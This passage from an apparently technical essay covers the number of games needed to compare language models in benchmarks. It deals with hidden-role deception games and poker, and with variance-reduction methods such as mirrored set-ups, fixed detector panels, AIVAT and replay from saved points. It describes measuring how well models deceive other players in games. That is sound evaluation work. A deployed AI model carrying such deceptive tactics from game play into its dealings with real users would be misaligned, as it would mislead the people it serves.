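Detecting a 50-point gap between two models would take every game in the benchmark. Adding models to a leaderboard further increases the number of games needed, because the gaps between neighbouring ranks get smaller. Confirming MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 25-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in Clocktower Radio's May standings would take about 1,500 games between the two, nearly as many as the 1,560 that all 27 models had played.

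Comparing models as deceivers takes more games than comparing their overall strength, because each game tests only one model as evil. Telling a 40% evil win rate from a 50% one takes 385 games per model, or 770 games in total, which cost about $40,000. Comparing all pairs of ten models takes 825 games per model and costs about $430,000 in total. If the games come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between games in the same group, the total rises to nearly 15,700 games and about $810,000.

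Plomecka and colleagues report spending on that scale for Game Arena, in which 39 models played 147,015 games for $1.438 million, or just under $10 a game. The ten types of game include chess, bargaining and poker, but not Werewolf. Poker made up only a fifth of the games played but 72.5% of the spending, because each 100-hand match cost $35.51.

The combined ratings have margins of about ±7 Elo points, but neighbouring models in the middle of the table are at most 9 points apart. Across the whole table, 48 of the 741 pairs remain unseparated. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge they chose the number of games per pair for practical reasons, not from a power calculation.

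## Designs and estimators that need fewer games

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck but is expensive. Evaluators can use fewer games if they give both models the same luck, or if they estimate how much luck contributed to each result and subtract it.

### Playing the same set-up twice

In duplicate bridge, every table plays the same deals, and players score by doing better than others who held the same cards. Poker players can likewise replay a deal with the seats swapped. Shadarevian and colleagues ran their betting games this way, in 20,206 pairs of deals.

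Softmax runs a poker ladder for AI players that deals each shuffled deck twice, moving the players halfway around the table for the second deal. In a two-player game, each player gets both sets of cards. At a table of six, each player gets the same two sets as the player opposite but different sets from the other four, so some luck in the cards remains.

The mirrored games on Clocktower Radio apply the same idea to hidden roles.

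To see how much this helps, let X and Y be the results of two deceivers in the same set-up, each with variance σ². If the results have a correlation of ρ, then

Var(X − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

For unrelated games, the correlation ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ². When ρ is 0.5, the variance falls to σ², so half as many games give the same precision. Telling a 40% win rate from a 50% one would then take about 193 games per model instead of 385. The formula also applies to mirrored games, because a model's total in those games depends on the difference between the two evil teams' results.

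Suppose A and B each play evil in the same 200 set-ups. Both win 65 of them, both lose 85, A alone wins 35, and B alone wins 15. A therefore wins 50% of its games and B wins 40%. If the games were unrelated, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points, but pairing reduces it to 3.5. Only the 50 set-ups in which one model won and the other lost provide evidence about which is better.

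### Why conversation limits the gain

In duplicate poker, the cards still to come are the same however the players bet. Much less stays fixed in a hidden-role game. The seed determines the roles and seats, but the first speaker says something different in each game, suspicion falls on different players, and by the second night different players have been eliminated.

The correlation may therefore be far below 0.5. In the repeated Spyfall games, the shared set-up produced a correlation of only about 0.12, which would reduce the number of games needed per model from 385 to 339. Pairing is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra effort.

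Software can also reduce the gain. Clocktower Radio's automated storyteller shuffles the order of play in every phase and makes some decisions at random. If a program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, one extra draw in a game changes every later draw. Giving each kind of event its own seed prevents this.

### The same detectors for both deceivers

Swapping sides makes a match between models A and B fair, but it doesn't separate skill at lying from skill at catching liars. Evaluators can test deception more directly by having A play the deceiver against detectors played by a third model, C, and then having B replace A in the same set-ups.

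This is close to measuring deception skill, D, with B as the reference player, especially if the evaluator fixes the night kills in advance, as Mini-Mafia does.

One detector model may have a peculiar weakness, so a panel of several is better. A new model only has to play the panel, and its results are comparable with older ones as long as the panel doesn't change. Open-weight models are safer choices for the panel because companies update and withdraw the models they host.

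Shadarevian and colleagues found some evidence that testing models against fixed opponents produces results similar to those of a tournament. They had language models write complete strategy programs for 20 of the betting games, then had three models play against these programs without seeing them. Each chip of advantage in the tournament corresponded to 0.92 chips against the programs, but the interval was wide (0.24 to 1.58) and the programs couldn't talk.

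*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) notes that its fixed opponent, a strong poker program that every player faces, never exploits a language model's predictability because it doesn't adapt. Detectors that remember nothing from earlier games have the same weakness, since they can't exploit a deceiver's habit of telling the same lie every time.

### Subtracting luck from poker results

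Poker researchers have gone further than pairing. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced an estimator that corrects each result for the luck in it. It needs a value function, which estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. The corrected result is

result − sum of [ value after each chance event − average value over everything that could have happened ]

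Suppose a player gets a king or a queen with equal probability, and on average wins 3 chips with the king and loses 1 with the queen. The true average is +1 chip per hand. An evaluator who doesn't know this guesses that a king is worth +2 and a queen −2. These guesses average zero, so the evaluator subtracts 2 chips from every result with a king and adds 2 to every result with a queen. The table compares this pair of guesses with two worse pairs.

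| Guessed value of king and queen | Corrected result with king | Corrected result with queen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| +2 and −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 and −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| −2 and +2 | +5 | −3 | +1 |

The average is right in every row, even when the evaluator rates the queen above the king. Kings and queens are equally likely, so the evaluator's adjustments for the two cards cancel out on average. A bad guess only makes the results more variable. With a good guess, a lucky run doesn't distort the average. For example, three kings in four hands give a raw average of +2 chips but a corrected average of +1.

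An earlier method, MIVAT, made this correction for cards only. AIVAT also applies it to the decisions of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If a program bluffs a third of the time in some position, the evaluator can treat its decision to bluff like a card that comes up with probability 1/3. AIVAT then averages over all the hands the known player could have held. The opponent couldn't see the player's hand and would have acted the same way against any of them, so the evaluator can calculate the result for each hand and weight it by how likely the known player was to reach that point with that hand.

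The reduction in games depends on how accurate the value function is. In a small poker game with a nearly perfect value function, knowing one player's strategy reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. The reduction was 75% when that player's opponent called or raised at random instead of playing as the value function assumed. In no-limit Texas Hold'em with a rough value function, the reduction was 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a 68% reduction means about a tenth as many hands.

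### DeepStack and Pluribus

Two well-known matches between people and poker programs used AIVAT. In one of them, in late 2016, DeepStack played two-player no-limit Hold'em against 33 professionals. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision takes about 44 times fewer hands (1/0.15²). *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that better value estimates lower the variance further, and DeepStack could use its own trained value function.

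Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which was more than four standard errors above zero, so the standard error was below 123. AIVAT barely changed the estimate, to 486, but reduced the standard error to below 25. The overall win was clear without AIVAT, but the results against individual players were too noisy to interpret. Eleven professionals finished their 3,000 hands, and with AIVAT, DeepStack's win was statistically significant against ten of them. With the 44-fold reduction in hands needed, 3,000 hands give about the same precision as 133,000 uncorrected ones.

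The luck correction mattered more for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. In 2019, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). After correction for luck with AIVAT, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that, from the chip counts alone, Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 88.

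The evidence from that match is decent but not overwhelming, since 48 is 1.92 standard errors above zero. That passed the one-sided test Brown and Sandholm used, but would have narrowly failed a two-sided one. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against one professional at a time and won 32 per hand, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm couldn't rank the individual professionals, because applying AIVAT to a player's decisions requires knowing how likely the player is to bet or fold, and nobody knows that for a person.

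### Choosing the value function after the games

The two-card argument assumes that the evaluator chose the values without looking at the results. Kim and Sandholm broke this assumption by fitting value functions to the same Pluribus hands they were evaluating. One function made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because every chip one player wins comes from another. With other value functions, they could produce apparent proof from the same hands that any chosen player had won, and also that the same player had lost. They advise settling on the value function before seeing the evaluation data.

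They also did not have Pluribus's action probabilities. Correcting for the cards alone, with an established method for learning the value function, lowered the standard error only from 88 to 85. Most of AIVAT's advantage in that match therefore came from using these probabilities.

Kim and Sandholm then gave less weight to hands whose values were uncertain, which reduced the standard error of their own estimator from 99 to 75. They describe this as needing 43% fewer hands. Their unweighted estimator was worse than counting chips, so the saving compared with counting chips is about 27%. Weighting can introduce bias if the weights are related to the results, although Kim and Sandholm estimated that the bias here was small.

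### Poker contests between language models

Provost and colleagues' benchmark applies AIVAT to language models. Each model played 5,000 hands against the same program, whose strategy the evaluators know. The table gives five results in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Chips won | Corrected for luck | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (Extra High) | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
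| GPT-5.4 (Extra High) | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

Measured by chips, GPT-5.4 beat the program easily and GPT-5.3 lost badly. After the AIVAT correction, both lost at about the same rate. AIVAT averages over the hands the program could have held, which reduces GPT-5.4's result from +29.1 to +5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the program's random choices, which happened to favour GPT-5.4, leaves −17.8.

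It is less clear how much the correction helped. Provost and colleagues say it divides the standard deviation by three, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* (2026), which used the same benchmark, reports a factor of 30. The larger figure fits the table better, because if the standard error of GPT-5.4's chip count were only three times 3.7, luck would have had to move its result by more than four standard errors.

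*PokerSkill* reports that leading language models cost $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands. At that rate, 150,000 uncorrected hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model, while 5,000 hands corrected with AIVAT give about the same precision.

Kaggle's Game Arena held a knockout poker tournament in February 2026 for the top eight models on its poker leaderboard. Kelly's announcement omits the number of hands and how the organisers dealt with lucky cards. In the later Game Arena schedule that Plomecka and colleagues describe, a poker match lasts 100 hands. In Burch and colleagues' no-limit games, the standard deviation was 13 big blinds for one hand, or 130 over 100 hands. A player who is better by 20 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge advantage, would therefore finish ahead in only about 56% of such matches. Without correcting for luck, a lead of that size would exceed its 95% margin of error only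 after about 16,000 hands.

A knockout is therefore more useful for entertainment than for measurement. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* made this distinction when Game Arena launched with chess in 2025. The exhibition was a knockout, but the ranking was based on more than a hundred matches between each pair of models.

Another approach is to have the models write programs that play poker instead of playing it directly. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues entered such programs in a six-player round robin in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* and averaged the results over several trials. Programs need very little compute to play a hand, so they can play enough hands for luck to average out, but the contest then also measures programming ability.

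### What a hidden-role version would need

A counterpart of AIVAT for Werewolf or Mafia needs a value function that estimates the deceivers' chance of winning from any position. Migdał's formula for the no-skill baseline could serve as a crude one, since it gives a win probability for any number of players and mafia. It ignores the conversation, but a poor value function wouldn't bias the result.

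The correction also needs the probabilities of the events. Evaluators know these for anything the software draws at random, such as roles, speaking order and tie-breaks, but correcting for such draws may save very few games. In Mini-Mafia, for example, the mafioso's advantage from speaking last accounts for less than 1% of the variance in single games.

Players' decisions probably matter more. Suppose one of six villagers is the Seer. Wolves who kill the Seer on the first night win 75% of their games, and the others win 45%. If the wolves choose their victim at random, they kill the Seer one time in six and win 50% overall. The evaluator would subtract 0.25 from the result when the wolves kill the Seer and add 0.05 when they kill anyone else. This correction removes only 5% of the variance, so a useful estimator would have to correct for many decisions in each game.

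Using the wrong probabilities biases the estimate. Suppose a model is good at guessing who the Seer is and kills the Seer half the time. Its true win rate is 60%, but an evaluator who assumed random kills would report 50%, because they would subtract part of the model's skill as if it were luck.

Language models offer a way around this because an evaluator can repeat the same decision. The evaluator has the same wolves choose a victim another 20 times from the same position and uses the average value of those choices as the expected value. The actual kill is one more draw from the same distribution, so the correction averages zero even though nobody knows the exact probabilities. This takes 20 short answers instead of 20 games, but it requires restoring the exact context the model had at that moment, including any private notes.

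The same method could work for messages. The evaluator would have the speaker write several alternatives, and another language model would read the conversation with each one and estimate the wolves' chance of winning. If that model misjudged which lies were convincing, the correction would remove less luck but wouldn't favour either deceiver. The same mistakes would bias the score if the evaluator used the model's estimates directly as the score.

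### Replaying from a saved point

Evaluators can also save a game in the middle and change a single message. Suppose the Seer has just accused a wolf. The evaluator gets a reply from model A and another from model B, inserts each into the same saved game, and has the same players finish it 50 times with each reply. If the wolves win 60% of the games after A's reply and 45% after B's, the estimated difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. The evaluator would therefore need to repeat the test from many saved positions.

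This method avoids the main weakness of paired games because everything before the message is identical, including the night kills. It also comes closer to D than an ordinary win rate does, because it measures how much a particular lie changes the wolves' chances of winning. It shows whether the lie affected who won, which a measure of what listeners believe does not.

Several choices can bias the comparison:

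- If the evaluator saves only games in which A's lie worked, A's reply will look better than it is. A rule fixed in advance, such as saving every game at the first accusation against a wolf, prevents this.
- If all the saved games come from A, its reply may fit the earlier messages better than B's does. The evaluator should save equal numbers of games from each model.
- If A continues as the wolf after its own reply and B after B's, the difference includes everything they do later. To isolate the reply, the same model has to finish both games, but it may handle a lie it wouldn't have told badly.

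Even an unbiased comparison of single replies misses deception that builds up slowly. Astra's Demon won trust by sacrificing a partner long before that trust helped it, and a test that started from the final accusation would not measure the effect of that sacrifice.

### Adjusting for what happened during the game

A simpler way to reduce variance is to adjust each result for something related to it. Kim and Sandholm give the general formula, known as a control variate. If v is the result, w is another measurement from the same game and ω is the known average of w, the adjusted result is

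v − c × (w − ω)

With the best choice of c, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.3 cuts the number of games needed by 9%, and a correlation of 0.6 cuts it by 36%.

The adjustment is safe if w depends only on things settled before the deceiver acts, such as how often other models have won from the same set-up. A measurement taken later in the game is usually more closely related to the result, but the deceiver may have influenced it.

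Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as the wolves and model B wins 50%. After the first day, the villagers' suspicion of the wolves averages 40 out of 100 for A and 50 for B. If each point of suspicion lowers the wolves' chance of winning by one percentage point, adjusting both models to the same level of suspicion eliminates the 10-point difference in win rate. But A's wolves attracted less suspicion because they lied better, so the adjustment removes the skill the evaluator wanted to measure.

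To use suspicion without this bias, the evaluator must compare each game with the same model's average. One way is to play many games to the end of the first day, then finish only a quarter of them. If the finished games had less suspicion than the model's average across all the games, the evaluator lowers its win rate accordingly. The evaluator should choose c in advance, because estimating it from the same few games can introduce a small bias.

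Adding unfinished games is more cost-effective than playing more full games only if the early measurement predicts the result very well. Suppose the first day costs a quarter as much as a whole game, so adding three unfinished games for every finished one raises the cost by 75%. If the correlation between suspicion and winning is 0.6, the unfinished games improve precision as much as playing 37% more full games, which would cost less. If the correlation is 0.9, they improve it as much as playing about 155% more full games, which would cost more.
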